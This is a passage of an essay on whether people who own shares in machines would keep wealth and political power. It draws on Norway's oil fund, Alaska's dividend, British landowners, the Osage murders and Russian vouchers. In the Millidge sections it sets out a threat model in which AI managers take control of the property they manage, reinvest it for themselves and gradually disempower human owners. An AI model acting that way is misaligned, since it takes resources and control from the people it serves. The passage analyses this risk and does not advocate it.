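The comparison with oil states makes the future look too bleak in some respects. Oman greatly improved its people's health on an oil income of about $8,000 a head. A fully automated economy might produce a hundred times as much per person, so even a ruler with only slight goodwill could afford to be generous. Rulers of oil states also have a reason to save because oil prices fluctuate, and that reason would be weaker if machine output kept growing. However, Equatorial Guinea's rulers could also have afforded to be generous and were not.

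### Norway's fund

Norway had strong political institutions long before it had oil. It adopted a constitution in 1814, gave women the vote in 1913, and discovered its first large oilfield in 1969. Voters could therefore remove any government that kept the oil revenue for itself.

The Norwegian state now puts its net income from oil and gas into a sovereign wealth fund, which was worth 22,014 billion kroner at the end of September 2026 (NRK, *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal*, 2026). It is the world's largest such fund, with more than $2 trillion (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Norway Sovereign Wealth Fund Loses Over $30 Bn in 3rd Quarter*, 2026). Its value is about 3.9 million kroner, or more than $400,000, per Norwegian.

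Individual Norwegians cannot withdraw a share of the country's sovereign wealth fund. Parliament decides each year how much of the fund to spend and on what. A guideline with broad support limits spending over time to the fund's expected return after inflation, which the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026) puts at 3%. The ministry sets the investment strategy, and parliament approves the most important choices. The central bank picks investments within that strategy without instructions from politicians.

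The guideline would allow the government to spend nearly 120,000 kroner per person each year. *The Revised National Budget* (Norwegian government, 2026) uses slightly less, 2.7% of the fund.

These decisions can threaten a government's survival. In December 2025, Norway's governing Labour Party reached a budget agreement with four left-wing parties only after a standoff that could have brought down the cabinet, as Solsvik and Fouche reported in *Norway government secures budget backing, preventing cabinet fall* (2025). The deal left out demands for a gradual phase-out of oil. A Norwegian who wants the money spent differently can vote for one of the smaller parties, with some chance of changing how it is spent.

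Norway shows that a democracy can manage an enormous public fortune without letting politicians steal it. It is a weaker test of whether governments support people they do not need. The finance ministry expects the fund to pay for about 27% of the 2026 budget, so most of the money still comes from taxing the rest of the economy, and Norwegian workers could seriously harm the government by stopping work.

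### Alaska's dividend

Alaska pays some of its oil wealth directly to residents. In 1976, voters amended the state constitution to put at least 25% of the state's mineral royalties and related income into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state can invest the principal but cannot spend it unless voters amend the constitution again. The fund's investment income does not have the same protection.

The legislature decided in 1980 to pay part of the income to residents as a dividend, with larger payments to people who had lived in Alaska longer. The US Supreme Court struck down that plan in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982) because it treated newcomers unequally. Alaska then paid everyone eligible the same amount, starting with $1,000 each in 1982.

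Under the formula in state law, the fund's managers add up its net income over five years, take 21% of the total and set aside half of that for dividends. If the fund earned $20 billion over five years, they would set aside $2.1 billion, enough to pay 600,000 people $3,500 each. Averaging the income over five years prevents one bad year on the stock market from wiping out the payment.

In 2016, the legislature approved about $1.36 billion for dividends under this formula. Governor Bill Walker vetoed nearly half of it, and each Alaskan received $1,022. Legislators could have overridden the veto with a three-quarters majority, but they did not hold a vote. According to the Associated Press (2017), Walker said he had cut the payment to make sure Alaskans would still get dividends in the future.

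State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. The constitution puts the fund's income into the state's general budget "unless otherwise provided by law", and they argued that the dividend formula was such a law, so the money should go to residents automatically. In *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), the Alaska Supreme Court disagreed. The constitution generally bars legislators from reserving revenue for one purpose in advance, and the court found that the 1976 amendment made an exception only for money going into the fund. The dividend therefore "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

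Since 2017, legislators have set the amount of Alaska's Permanent Fund dividend in budget negotiations (Petersburg Pilot, *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3*, 2024). In April 2026, the state House voted 21 to 19 for a budget with a $1,500 dividend (Smith, *Alaska House passes draft operating budget with a $1,500 PFD*, 2026). Residents ended up with $1,200, including $200 for energy costs (Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division, *2026 PFD Amount*, 2026). The basic dividend of $1,000 was the same as in 2025, when it was the lowest ever after adjusting for inflation (Sabbatini, *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1*, 2026).

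By then the fund had grown to $91.9 billion and had sent the state $3.8 billion, about two-thirds of the revenue that legislators can spend freely, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). The 2026 payments cost about a fifth as much as that transfer.

### A share or a gift

Alaskans have tried to defend the dividend with their votes. In 1999, 83% of voters opposed using some of the fund's earnings to balance the budget. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising full dividends and repayment of earlier cuts, but the legislature refused to fund most of what he had promised. Voters also want schools and roads, and Alaska has no state income or sales tax, so cutting the dividend is often the easiest way to pay for them.

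Cutting Alaska's Permanent Fund dividend by $1,000 per person takes 5% of the income of someone with $20,000 a year, but 0.5% of the income of someone with $200,000. Keithley (2026), in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response*, argues that the dividend gives poorer families the kind of investment income that rich families already have. In 2024, the top fifth of American households by income received an average of about $10,200 from interest, dividends, rent and other property, compared with about $1,300 for the middle fifth. The 2026 dividend was worth $4,800 to a family of four.

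The dividend could also give people more political power by making them more likely to vote. This is hard to test in Alaska because nearly everyone became eligible at once, so there is no similar group without the money to compare them with. Better evidence comes from North Carolina, where the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians began sharing its casino profits equally among its members in the 1990s. Randall Akee and colleagues used a study that was already following Cherokee children and their non-Cherokee neighbours. In 2018 they reported that the payments made no difference to whether parents voted, but made children from poorer families more likely to vote when they grew up. On that evidence, a dividend may take a generation to affect turnout.

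An Alaskan has a weaker claim on the Alaska Permanent Fund than a shareholder has on a company. She cannot sell her claim, leave it to her children or keep it if she moves to another state. The state owns the investments, and a majority of legislators can decide to pay her nothing in a given year.

But unlike someone who relies on a donor, she has an enforceable right to the same payment as other eligible residents, though not to a payment of any particular size. Once the legislature has set the amount, officials must pay everyone who qualifies, and *Zobel* prevents them from favouring long-standing residents. People who were refused dividends because of a criminal conviction can now ask for the missing payments if a court has overturned the conviction.

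### Bread without votes

Citizens of ancient Rome kept a public grain benefit for centuries after they could no longer elect their leaders. In 123 BC, the politician Gaius Gracchus had a law passed that let citizens in the city buy grain cheaply each month. Clodius made the grain free in 58 BC. Under Augustus, about 200,000 men each received roughly 33 kilograms a month, enough to feed one person and part of a family.

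Tiberius ended popular elections in AD 14, but emperors kept giving free grain to people in Rome. In the 270s, the emperor Aurelian replaced the grain with bread and added free pork. Emperors were still feeding people in Rome in the fifth century. Constantinople, the eastern capital, had its own bread handout from 332 until 618, when the emperor Heraclius stopped it as Persian armies were taking Egypt, which supplied the grain.

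This is a strong counterexample to the claim that governments stop supporting people who lose the vote. But Romans could still riot, and an emperor who lived among a million of them had good reason to keep them fed. During a shortage in AD 51, a crowd trapped the emperor Claudius in the Forum and pelted him with crusts of bread. He then offered to cover the losses of merchants who shipped grain to the city in winter. Poor people in the countryside, who could not threaten an emperor in this way, got no free grain.

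Fear of riots explains less about the later empire, because emperors seldom lived in Rome from the late third century but continued to feed it. They may still have worried about losing the city to a rival, as happened in 306, when plans to tax Rome helped Maxentius seize power there. Tradition and prestige probably mattered too, since an emperor who ended the handout would have looked weaker or less generous than his predecessors.

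According to his biographer Suetonius, Augustus considered abolishing Rome's free grain distributions because he thought they discouraged farming, but he kept them because he was sure that someone would one day bring them back to win popularity. Competition for popularity would protect a benefit for as long as ambitious politicians wanted the support of ordinary people, but it would offer little protection if a rival could take power with machines alone.

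### Making a benefit into property

The American lawyer Charles Reich wanted courts to give people firmer rights to public benefits. In "The New Property" (1964), an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, he argued that government had become a major source of wealth. Millions of people depended on it for pensions, public jobs, contracts, or licences to practise medicine or drive a taxi. Officials could attach conditions to these or take them away, so recipients had to be careful about their politics and private lives. Private property had once given people a place where the state could not easily interfere, and Reich wanted rights to benefits to give them similar protection.

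One of his examples was Ephram Nestor, the deported immigrant who lost his pension. The Supreme Court had ruled against Nestor five to four. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote for the majority that treating pensions as property would deprive Congress of the flexibility it needed to adapt Social Security to changing conditions. This is a serious argument, because if every pension rule were a property right, Congress would have to compensate people whenever it raised the retirement age, even if it had run out of money.

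Reich's article influenced the Supreme Court six years later. John Kelly, a disabled man in New York, lost his welfare payments after he moved out of a hotel where a caseworker had told him to live. The city would hear his side only after it had stopped paying him. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Court ruled 5–3 that officials must hold a hearing before they cut off someone's welfare. Justice William Brennan cited Reich and wrote that such benefits might be "more like 'property' than a 'gratuity'".

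The ruling took away much of the power that had made the caseworker resemble a patron. She could no longer stop a man's income just for disobeying her. But the Court protected only people who met the eligibility rules, which Congress could still change. In 1996 Congress replaced the main federal welfare programme for families with one that gives nobody a legal entitlement to help. The number of recipients fell by more than half in five years, partly because the economy was growing and more mothers found work.

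Social Security has fared much better, although pensioners have no stronger property right to it than Nestor did. Congress has raised the retirement age and taxed some benefits, but it has never come close to ending the pensions of people who already receive them. Nearly every American worker expects a pension, and older people vote in large numbers. Votes have protected most pensioners better than property law has, but Nestor had been deported to Bulgaria and could not vote.

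A constitution can protect a benefit from a hostile legislature as well as from officials. Alaskans could amend theirs to guarantee the dividend if two-thirds of each house and a majority of voters agreed. Many legislators oppose the guarantee, partly because it would bind them even in years when they needed the money for schools.

Such a guarantee works only while the government obeys the constitution. Kuwait's constitution required an election within two months of a dissolution of the Assembly, and restored the old Assembly's powers if none was held. The emir suspended that article on the day he dissolved the Assembly.

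## Whether owners who do not work keep their wealth

Owners can also lose their position without anyone breaking the law. In the 1870s, a few thousand families owned most of the land in Britain, lived on the rents and held most cabinet seats. Fifty years later, they were selling their estates, the richest man in the country was a shipowner, and the House of Lords could no longer block a budget.

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), the AI researcher Beren Millidge supposes that humans own all the capital when machines take over the economy, and that everything happens gradually and peacefully. He still expects the share of wealth held by humans, who would live on the income from machines, to shrink towards nothing.

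### Why owners might fall behind

Before the Industrial Revolution, most capital was farmland, and owners knew roughly what a field would produce. Factories and railways were riskier, but they could earn far more and keep growing. A man who started with one mill could become richer than an earl with 10,000 acres. Millidge expects AI to create new kinds of capital too, and he thinks people who own today's kinds may be slow to switch.

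The earl could have protected himself by buying a small piece of every new company, but Millidge doubts that anyone can do this. Most of the growth in an economic revolution comes from a few new industries, and often from new firms. Index funds mostly hold established companies, and no fund holds every start-up. Some of the best new firms also need little outside money because they can reinvest their profits, so their founders keep most of the gains.

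Newcomers also keep some of the value they create with other people's property. A landlord who knew what a field would yield could set a rent that took nearly everything the tenant did not need to live on. He could not do the same to a mill owner, because he had little idea what a mill would earn. Suppose human owners rent identical data centres to three AI-run businesses, which would pay at most $100, $70 and $50 an hour. If the owners don't know these limits and charge everyone the same price, they do best by charging $50. They collect $150 an hour, and the businesses keep a combined $70 an hour that they can invest.

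The newcomers then earn a return on what they have kept. In a fast-growing economy, their wealth can soon far exceed the original owners' wealth, even if that is growing too.

Millidge's last reason is that human owners might lose control of their companies long before they lose their shares. Managers know far more about a company than its investors do, and investors usually step in only to prevent the worst abuses. AI managers would know even more than human ones, work faster and coordinate with each other more easily.

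### How fast the owners' share would shrink

Millidge uses a 1% leak to show how these losses add up. If the original owners' share of all wealth shrinks by 1% in each round of investment, they have 0.99<sup>*n*</sup> of it left after *n* rounds, so half is gone after 69 rounds.

That calculation lets old wealth leak away along with new wealth. But an earl who misses the railway boom still has his land. Suppose instead that only new wealth leaks, and that the owners keep a fraction *k* of the growth on their holdings. Each time the economy doubles, $100 of their wealth becomes $100 × (1 + *k*), when they would need $200 to keep up. If they started with everything, their share after *n* doublings is

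*s* = ((1 + *k*)/2)<sup>*n*</sup>

| Share of growth the owners keep | Doublings until they have half of all wealth | Doublings until they have 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 138 | 919 |
| 90% | 14 | 90 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 16 |

A 1% leak of this kind hardly matters. After 138 doublings, the economy would have grown by a 42-digit factor, and it would surely run out of energy and materials long before that. A 50% leak is much more serious, and Millidge thinks that existing owners probably capture less than half of new value today. At that rate, the owners would be down to 1% after 16 doublings, which would take about 375 years at 3% annual growth, or 16 years if the economy doubled every year.

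The formula also assumes that the owners reinvest everything they keep. If they spent their income instead, as the citizens with off switches do in the earlier example, their share would shrink even with no leak.

The size of the leak affects only the speed of the decline. Millidge's conclusion depends more on his assumption that the leaked wealth goes to AI systems. If it goes to a human founder, wealth has moved from one person to another, and humans still own everything. The human share falls only if AI systems can own property, or control property they are supposed to manage for someone else, and can reinvest the proceeds for their own purposes.

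Millidge accepts that companies have little direct reason to build AI systems that work on their own behalf, since obedient ones are more useful. He expects independent systems to appear anyway, through mistakes, through malice, or because people gradually relax their control. He therefore wants governments to keep AI systems from forming populations that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs.

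### The opposite prediction

Trammell and Patel expect the heirs of the richest early owners to end up with nearly everything. They agree that new companies have helped to break up old fortunes. But they think this will stop when the entrepreneurs are themselves "pieces of capital, owned and passed down", because the people with old fortunes will then own the entrepreneurs who might otherwise have overtaken them.

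In *Machine intelligence and capital*, Christiano explains that earlier owners could not keep their share of the world because the most valuable resource was people, and no owner, however rich, could control the next generation. But whoever builds a machine can own it and much of what it produces. Christiano therefore thinks the distribution of wealth soon after human-level AI arrives could last for a very long time, although he also worries that much of the influence could pass to machines with values unlike ours.

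Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises a simpler version of this prediction. If everyone has an equally good AI adviser, everyone earns the same rate of return, and each person's share of total wealth stays the same as when the machines took over.

*Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, objects that they implicitly assume humans will remain the main owners of capital. If AI systems could own capital, they would be the best investors and would eventually hold nearly all of it. The reply also questions whether anyone would keep respecting human property, since groups that were rich but had little power have often had their wealth taken.

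The two predictions disagree about whether machines or billionaires' heirs will gain a larger share of total wealth, but neither is good for someone with a small holding. If her holding grows by 5% a year in an economy that grows by 10%, her share of total wealth halves every 15 years.

### What happened to Britain's landowners

The historian William Rubinstein estimated that landowners made up more than half of the richest people in Britain until about 1880. The greatest landowners remained richer than the richest businessmen until 1914 or later. Scott (2020), in *Britain's inter-war super-rich, the 1928/9 'millionaire list'*, studied a list that the tax authorities had made of people with incomes above £50,000. He identified 319 of them, about 73% of the list. By contrast with the earlier period, some 90% of those 319 had made or inherited their fortunes in business other than land.

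The shipping magnate Sir John Ellerman had the highest income on the list, £1,553,000. His father, an immigrant corn broker, had left an estate of £600. The dukes of Bedford and Westminster, the richest aristocrats, came seventh and eighth, with £360,000 and £336,000. Most of the other businessmen also ran their companies rather than living on dividends, which fits Millidge's view that managers of new industries overtake the owners of old ones.

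From the 1870s, railways and steamships brought cheap American grain to Britain, which made farming there less profitable. Some landlords' farm incomes fell by half in less than 20 years because tenants would no longer pay as much rent, even though the land was as fertile as ever.

*Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (Bond and Morton, 2022) found that hereditary peers did not become poorer during the farming depression, either in absolute terms or relative to other people. It used probate records, which show what people owned when they died, to test the view in David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990) that the aristocracy's collapse began in those years. It dates the serious decline in peers' wealth to the Second World War. Between the wars, newly ennobled businessmen, who were much richer than the old landed peers, had kept the average up.

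The lesser landowners also kept their wealth. Rothery's *The wealth of the English landed gentry, 1870–1935* traces the estates of 250 landowners in Devon, Hertfordshire and Lincolnshire and finds that their personal wealth held up because they had moved some of it out of farming. An 1882 law had made this easier by letting the head of a family sell land that his ancestors had tied up for their descendants. This is evidence against Millidge's claim that owners cannot follow an economy as it changes. These landowners stayed rich without owning every new firm, although their wealth did not keep up with Ellerman's.

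Their political losses were harder to reverse. In 1909, the House of Lords, where hereditary peers had most of the seats, rejected a budget that raised taxes on land and large fortunes. The government won two elections and threatened to create hundreds of new peers, and the Lords then accepted the Parliament Act of 1911. They could no longer block taxes and could only delay most other laws, for about two years. The top rate of death duty, a tax on what people left to their heirs, rose from 8% in 1894 to 40% in 1919 and 80% after the Second World War.

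Landowners sold heavily during these years. In 1921, the *Estates Gazette* reported that about a quarter of the land in England and Wales had changed hands in four years. Rothery gives the usual estimate of around 6 million acres between 1910 and 1921, which other historians have questioned. Rothery also says that sitting tenants bought most of the gentry estates sold. Some sellers had lost confidence in farming. *England Changing Hands* (2016) also describes F. M. L. Thompson's suggestion that landowners were making themselves "moving targets" for radical politicians. A duke's 50,000 acres were easy to find and tax, but if he sold them and bought shares, he could spread his money across several industries and countries.

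Cummins (2021), in *Where Is the Middle Class?*, found that the share of English wealth held by the richest 1% as a whole fell from 73% to 20% between 1892 and 1992. Bond and Morton therefore blame the aristocracy's losses mainly on post-war politics and taxes, and less on its old-fashioned habits. Ellerman's success is a good example of the dilution Millidge describes, but most of the later decline happened because voters chose governments that taxed the rich.

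### Comfort without power

Losing power did not make most aristocrats poor. According to The Conversation's *The British aristocracy*, the average hereditary peer left over £20 million in today's money in the early twentieth century, about £5 million after the Second World War and nearly £15 million in the decade after 2008. These figures exclude money held in family trusts. On average, peers stayed in the richest 1% throughout. In 1928, the duke of Bedford's income was still seven times the threshold for the millionaires' list, but his fellow peers in the House of Lords could no longer veto the taxes on it.

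Dilution would work the same way. Once total wealth had doubled 16 times, owners who kept half of the growth on their holdings would have 1% of it, but they would be about 650 times as rich as at the start. Millidge thinks that nearly everyone might live in great abundance while the human share of the economy shrank. He compares these people to the descendants of a minor aristocrat, who have less power than their ancestors but much better medicine.

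This comfort would be safe only if the owners of the other 99% did not interfere with it. They could outbid humans for land and energy, or change the rules. Millidge expects humans to keep political power on Earth for longer than economic power, which would give them some protection. Britain's landowners lost political power first. They were still very rich in 1911 but could not stop later governments from taxing them.

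Readers of Millidge's essay have replied that the aristocracy is a poor warning because so many of its heirs are still rich. Figures from Belgium seem to support them. The Brussels Times' *A dying breed?* reports that only 54 of the country's 500 richest families are noble, but that those 54 own 56% of the group's wealth. However, some of these families made their money in industry and received their titles afterwards. The Solvays, who manufactured chemicals, became noble only about a century ago. British peers are also unusual because, unlike nobles in Russia and China, they lived through industrialisation without a revolution or a foreign occupation.

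A stronger reply is that owners would no longer know less than the managers of their companies if each owner had an AI that was fully loyal to her and as capable as any other. By analogy, suppose aristocrats had owned 60% of Britain's capital in 1800, and 60% of all industrialists and workers had wanted only to make them richer. Those industrialists and workers would have built the new fortunes for the aristocrats. Loyal AI would also help owners find promising start-ups and bargain harder over rent.

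This would answer most of Millidge's argument, but it requires AI that is loyal to each owner. A small investor would probably rent her AI from a large company, which could design it to favour the company's own funds. Loyal advisers would also be little help if the government decided to take her shares, just as the earl's loyal solicitors did not spare him death duty.

### The Osage headrights

The Osage Nation, a Native American people, bought a reservation in what is now Oklahoma in the 1870s. In 1906, Congress divided the surface land among individual Osages, but the tribe kept the oil and gas underneath in common. Each of the 2,229 people on the tribal roll received a headright, an equal share of the oil and gas income. Owners generally could not sell their headrights but could leave them to their heirs.

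Oil companies soon made the Osages some of the richest people in the world. By 1925, one headright paid about $13,000 a year, several times a skilled worker's wage, and some Osages had inherited more than one. The oil companies needed the Osages' permission to drill but not their labour, so the owners lived much as people with shares in machines might.

White officials claimed that many Osages could not manage money, and judged whether an Osage was "competent" partly by ancestry. County courts appointed guardians, mostly local white businessmen and lawyers, to control Osages' spending. A 1921 federal law let adults whom officials had not certified as competent receive only $4,000 a year of their own income.

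The guardians had many ways to steal. In *Killers of the Flower Moon* (2017), David Grann describes one who bought a car for $250 and sold it for $1,250 to the person whose money he managed. A government study estimated that guardians had taken at least $8 million by 1925. Victims could complain to the county court, but that court had appointed the guardians.

Other people wanted the headrights themselves, which they could inherit but not buy. Ernest Burkhart, the nephew of a powerful white rancher named William Hale, had married an Osage woman named Mollie Kyle. In 1921, a gunman killed Mollie's sister Anna Brown. Their mother, Lizzie, died two months later, probably of poison. In 1923, a bomb destroyed the house of another sister, Rita Smith, and killed Rita, her husband and their servant. Each death in the family left Mollie with more oil income, and Burkhart could expect to inherit from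 her. Mollie also became seriously ill, but recovered after she got away from the people treating her.

Local officials failed to solve the murders, and some people who tried to investigate were killed. The tribal council asked the federal government for help and helped pay for the investigation. Agents from the bureau that later became the FBI built a case against Hale, who had also arranged the murder of Henry Roan, an Osage man whose life he had insured for $25,000. Burkhart and Hale received life sentences, but both later got parole. The official count was about two dozen murders, but Grann and other researchers believe there were many more.

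In 1925, Congress barred people who were not Osage from inheriting headrights from anyone with at least half Osage ancestry. This removed the main reason for an outsider to marry and murder an owner. Outsiders kept the headrights they already had, and people and institutions outside the tribe still hold about a quarter of all headrights. The Osages later sued the federal government for mismanaging their oil money, and in 2011 it agreed to pay them $380 million.

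Throughout, the law recognised the Osages as the owners of their oil. Officials could take control of the income by declaring the owners incapable of managing it. In an economy too complicated for people to understand, a government could say the same about almost everyone and appoint AI guardians that charged high fees. The Osage case also shows a danger in banning the sale of shares, as some supporters of universal capital propose. A similar ban kept swindlers from buying headrights cheaply, but until 1925 it left murder as a way to get them.

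### Paying the landlords and driving them out

Governments have often taken land from owners openly. In Ireland, where a few thousand landlords owned most of the farms, tenants organised rent strikes in 1879, and courts began cutting rents in 1881. In 1903, the British government lent tenants the money to buy their farms, repayable over more than 68 years, and paid each landlord who sold his estate a 12% bonus. Landlords received the price and the bonus in cash, which they could invest where their tenants could not reach it. Within about a decade, most Irish farmers owned their land or were buying it.

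During 1917, peasants seized estates across Russia, and the army, itself mostly peasants, would not stop them. The day after the Bolsheviks took power in November, they issued a decree that ended landlords' ownership "without any compensation". Nobles who escaped could live on any money they had abroad, but most of the nobility's wealth was in land and houses.

The Irish landlords got better terms than the Russian landowners because they had allies in government. Lord Lansdowne, the foreign secretary, owned a large estate in County Kerry, and the governing Conservatives thought that buying out the landlords would weaken the demand for Irish self-government. The landlords were already losing their fight with the tenants, but the British state was willing to pay to end it. Russian landowners had depended on the tsar, and they lost his protection when he abdicated in March 1917.

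### What protected owners

Courts protected owners only when someone more powerful backed them. Irish landlords could rely on the British state to honour a contract of sale. The Bolsheviks abolished Russia's courts within weeks of taking the land, so landowners had nowhere to sue. In Oklahoma, the courts worked well for the guardians but helped the Osages only after federal agents, who did not depend on the county's leading citizens, took over the case.

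The British gentry benefited from being able to sell land and buy shares. But owners who want to escape a threatened seizure need a buyer who fears it less than they do. A rich investor would have paid little for an estate that he expected the government to take from him. Tenants had less reason to fear seizure, because a politician willing to tax a duke would hesitate to take farms from thousands of voters. Shareholders in a company that the government was threatening to seize could have more trouble finding a buyer, since the share price would collapse as soon as investors heard the news.

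Votes protected owners better when there were many of them. Britain's landowners had relied on their inherited seats in the House of Lords, and when those seats lost their power, there were too few landowners to win elections. The Osages owned their oil equally, but they were a small minority in their own county. If everyone owned part of the machines, the owners would be a majority, and any party that proposed taking their shares would lose most of the voters. Belonging to such a majority would have helped the duke of Bedford in 1911, but not a Russian landowner in November 1917. The Bolsheviks lost a national election a few weeks after taking his land, but they kept power and dissolved the elected assembly.

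## Whether small owners control what they own

If most voters owned shares in the companies that ran the machines, they could protect those shares at elections and still have little say over the companies. In the early 1990s, Russia gave nearly every citizen a claim on state industry, and within a few years a small number of managers and businessmen controlled most of it.

### Income and votes

A share usually gives its owner part of any dividends the company pays and a vote on who sits on the board. But a company can sell shares without votes, as Snap, the maker of Snapchat, did when it listed on the stock market in 2017. Mark Zuckerberg owns about an eighth of Meta, but most of his shares carry ten votes each, so he casts about 60% of the votes.

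Shareholders' income depends partly on their votes, because the directors they elect decide how much of the profit to pay out. An owner who dislikes a low dividend can usually sell some shares instead. If the law doesn't let her sell and she has no influence over the board, she has to accept what the directors give her, as a client does with a patron.

### Why small owners leave the voting to others

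Suppose a woman owns $10,000 of shares in a company worth $10 billion, and a better board would raise the company's value by 1%. The company would gain $100 million in value, and her shares would gain $100. She would need several evenings to find out which candidates deserve her vote, and her millionth of the votes is very unlikely to decide the result. In 2025, small investors voted only 28% of their shares, compared with 76.6% for institutions (Society for Corporate Governance, 2025).

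Institutions such as mutual funds and pension funds own most American shares. Eldar and Van Loo (2023), in *Unequal Ownership*, put the figure at about 72% of listed shares. The managers of these funds usually cast the votes, and they have little to gain from voting well. Suppose an index fund owns 8% of a $10 billion company, and a better board would raise the company's value by 1%. The fund's investors would be $8 million richer. A manager who charges 0.05% a year would earn an extra $4,000 a year, which would not pay for a week of an analyst's time. Rival funds that held the company would gain too, without doing any of the work.

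Fund managers therefore spend little on voting. Hu, Bishop and Partnoy write in *Mirror Voting* (2026) that a dozen or so people at BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street vote on behalf of millions of investors who never see a ballot. Semafor's *Activist investors are losing the Big Three* reports that the three companies own roughly 20% of the US stock market. Vanguard supported only 8.6% of the candidates who challenged existing boards, State Street 11% and BlackRock 14%.

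Shareholders as a whole seldom overrule a board either. They passed 13 of the 334 shareholder proposals put to a vote in the year to June 2026, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Season-end Summary of Shareholder Voting on 14a-8 Proposals*. Many of the proposals and challengers may have deserved to lose, but small investors have little way of knowing whether those who voted on their behalf examined each one closely enough to judge.

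### Letting investors choose

Some fund managers now let investors decide how a fund votes on their behalf. Vanguard (2026) offers this choice on about $4 trillion of assets, and 507,000 investors with $151 billion have taken it up. There are six times as many of them as in 2025, but they hold less than 4% of the eligible assets. At BlackRock, clients with $923 billion of the $3.96 trillion eligible have joined its programme, but Hu and colleagues say that fewer than 5% of the small investors it invited did so.

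Investors express more interest than this in surveys. *SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (Almazora, 2026) cites a poll for Vanguard in which 85% said it was important for managers to consider their preferences. Vanguard's investors only pick one of five general policies, so they do not have to study each company. Even so, investors with two-thirds of the participating money chose to follow the company's board or Vanguard's own policy.

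Index fund managers may also stop voting if their clients agree, as the SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers* confirmed in December 2026. Or they can use mirror voting, in which a fund splits its votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders. Hu and colleagues estimated that if index funds had used mirror voting from 2005 to 2025, only 12 of about 645,000 results would have changed, compared with about 2,000 if the funds had abstained.

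The estimate suggests that index funds have rarely overruled the other shareholders, although most of the votes were routine. But mirror voting would be a poor rule for a country that had given everyone shares. Suppose citizens owned 60% of a company through index funds and other investors owned 40%. An investor with just over 20% of the company would have a majority of that 40%, so most of the citizens' votes would automatically follow his.

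### What spare wealth can buy

Property can also give people power over governments, but only if they own a lot of it. In *Property and Political Power* (2021), the philosopher Rutger Claassen argues that owners can turn property into political power only if they don't need it to live on. He calls such property "discretionary property".

Suppose a normal standard of living costs $40,000 a year and shares return 5%. A woman with $800,000 of shares needs all her income to live on. A man with $80 million of shares has 100 times her wealth, but after the same living costs he has $3.96 million a year left for lobbyists, think tanks and newspapers, and she has nothing left. Doubling everyone's shares would give her $40,000 a year to spare and him almost $8 million.

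Claassen therefore thinks guaranteeing everyone a minimum amount of property is not enough. He also wants a limit on how many times richer the richest can be than the poorest, though he finds it hard to say what the limit should be. A million small owners who each gave $10 a year could outspend the man with $80 million, but someone would have to persuade them to give.

Claassen draws on *Oligarchy* (2011) by the political scientist Jeffrey Winters, who studied how very rich people use their wealth to defend it. A warlord pays his own soldiers, but the rich in a democracy rely on the state to protect their property, with police and courts that other taxpayers help to fund. They can then spend their money on lawyers, accountants and lobbyists who reduce their taxes.

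On this account, the rich would help defend the courts that protect a small shareholder's property, but would also have reason to fight any tax that paid for the next generation's shares. They have often lost such fights, at least while most voters had jobs.

### Owners who are also customers

Eldar and Van Loo argue that spreading ownership could change how companies behave as well as who receives the profits. The share of American corporate stock held by the bottom 90% of households fell from about 22% in 2000 to 11%, even though more households owned some stock.

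Households between the middle and the top tenth own about 11% of the stock but do about 66% of consumer spending. If companies raised prices enough to take another $1 billion from consumers and passed it all to shareholders, these households would pay $660 million and get back $110 million. They would be better off if the companies they partly own charged less. If their share of the stock matched their share of spending, they would get back the extra they paid, but the higher prices would still stop them from buying some things they wanted.

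Eldar and Van Loo also model a market with two firms whose managers give customers' interests more weight as customers own more of the firm. Once customers own half, both firms charge the price that full competition would produce. But real managers may ignore thousands of small owners who never vote. Eldar and Van Loo suggest requiring fund managers to find out what their investors want, and letting investors use an app to pass their votes to someone they trust.

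### Russia's vouchers

From October 1992, every Russian, including children, could collect a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles, and about 144 million people did. They could sell the voucher, hand it to an investment fund or use it to bid for shares in state companies. By the time the scheme ended in mid-1994, about 15,000 medium and large companies had taken part.

Many people sold their vouchers for cash, for about $4 to just over $20. Others gave them to investment funds, some of which vanished. Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, who had worked on the scheme, wrote in *Privatizing Russia* (1995) that the auction prices valued all of Russian industry at under $12 billion, or about $80 for each Russian.

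People who worked in a company got better terms than the general public. About three-quarters of companies chose an option that let their workers and managers buy 51% of the voting shares at a price taken from old accounts. Consumer prices had risen about 26-fold in 1992, so the shares cost them very little. In *Kremlin Capitalism* (1997), Joseph Blasi and colleagues found that workers and managers together owned around 65% of the average privatised company.

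In Russia's privatized companies, workers owned far more shares than managers, but the managers usually kept control. They could dismiss a worker who voted against them or sold to an outsider. Many companies kept their own lists of shareholders, so a manager could refuse to record a sale he disliked. When companies fell months behind with wages, workers who needed cash sold their shares cheaply, often to their managers. Bernard Black, Reinier Kraakman and Anna Tarassova, who had advised on Russia's company law, described in 2000 how managers then drained companies by selling the companies' products at low prices to firms the managers owned privately.

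Some of the biggest Russian fortunes came instead from deals in 1995, when bankers lent the government money against its shares in oil and metals companies and took the shares when it did not repay the loans. Even without those deals, the vouchers had left most citizens with no influence over industry.

Shareholders in an automated economy would have no employer who could fire them for how they voted, but they might be as short of cash as Russian workers were.

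### The Czech funds

Czechoslovakia's scheme gave workers no such advantage. In 1992, about 8.5 million adults each paid roughly a week's wages for a book of points to bid for shares in nearly 1,500 companies. Few knew which companies were worth having, so investment funds offered to choose for them. Viktor Kožený, a Harvard graduate in his twenties, promised people who joined his Harvard funds, which had no connection to the university, ten times their money in a year and a day. Investment funds ended up with about 72% of the points.

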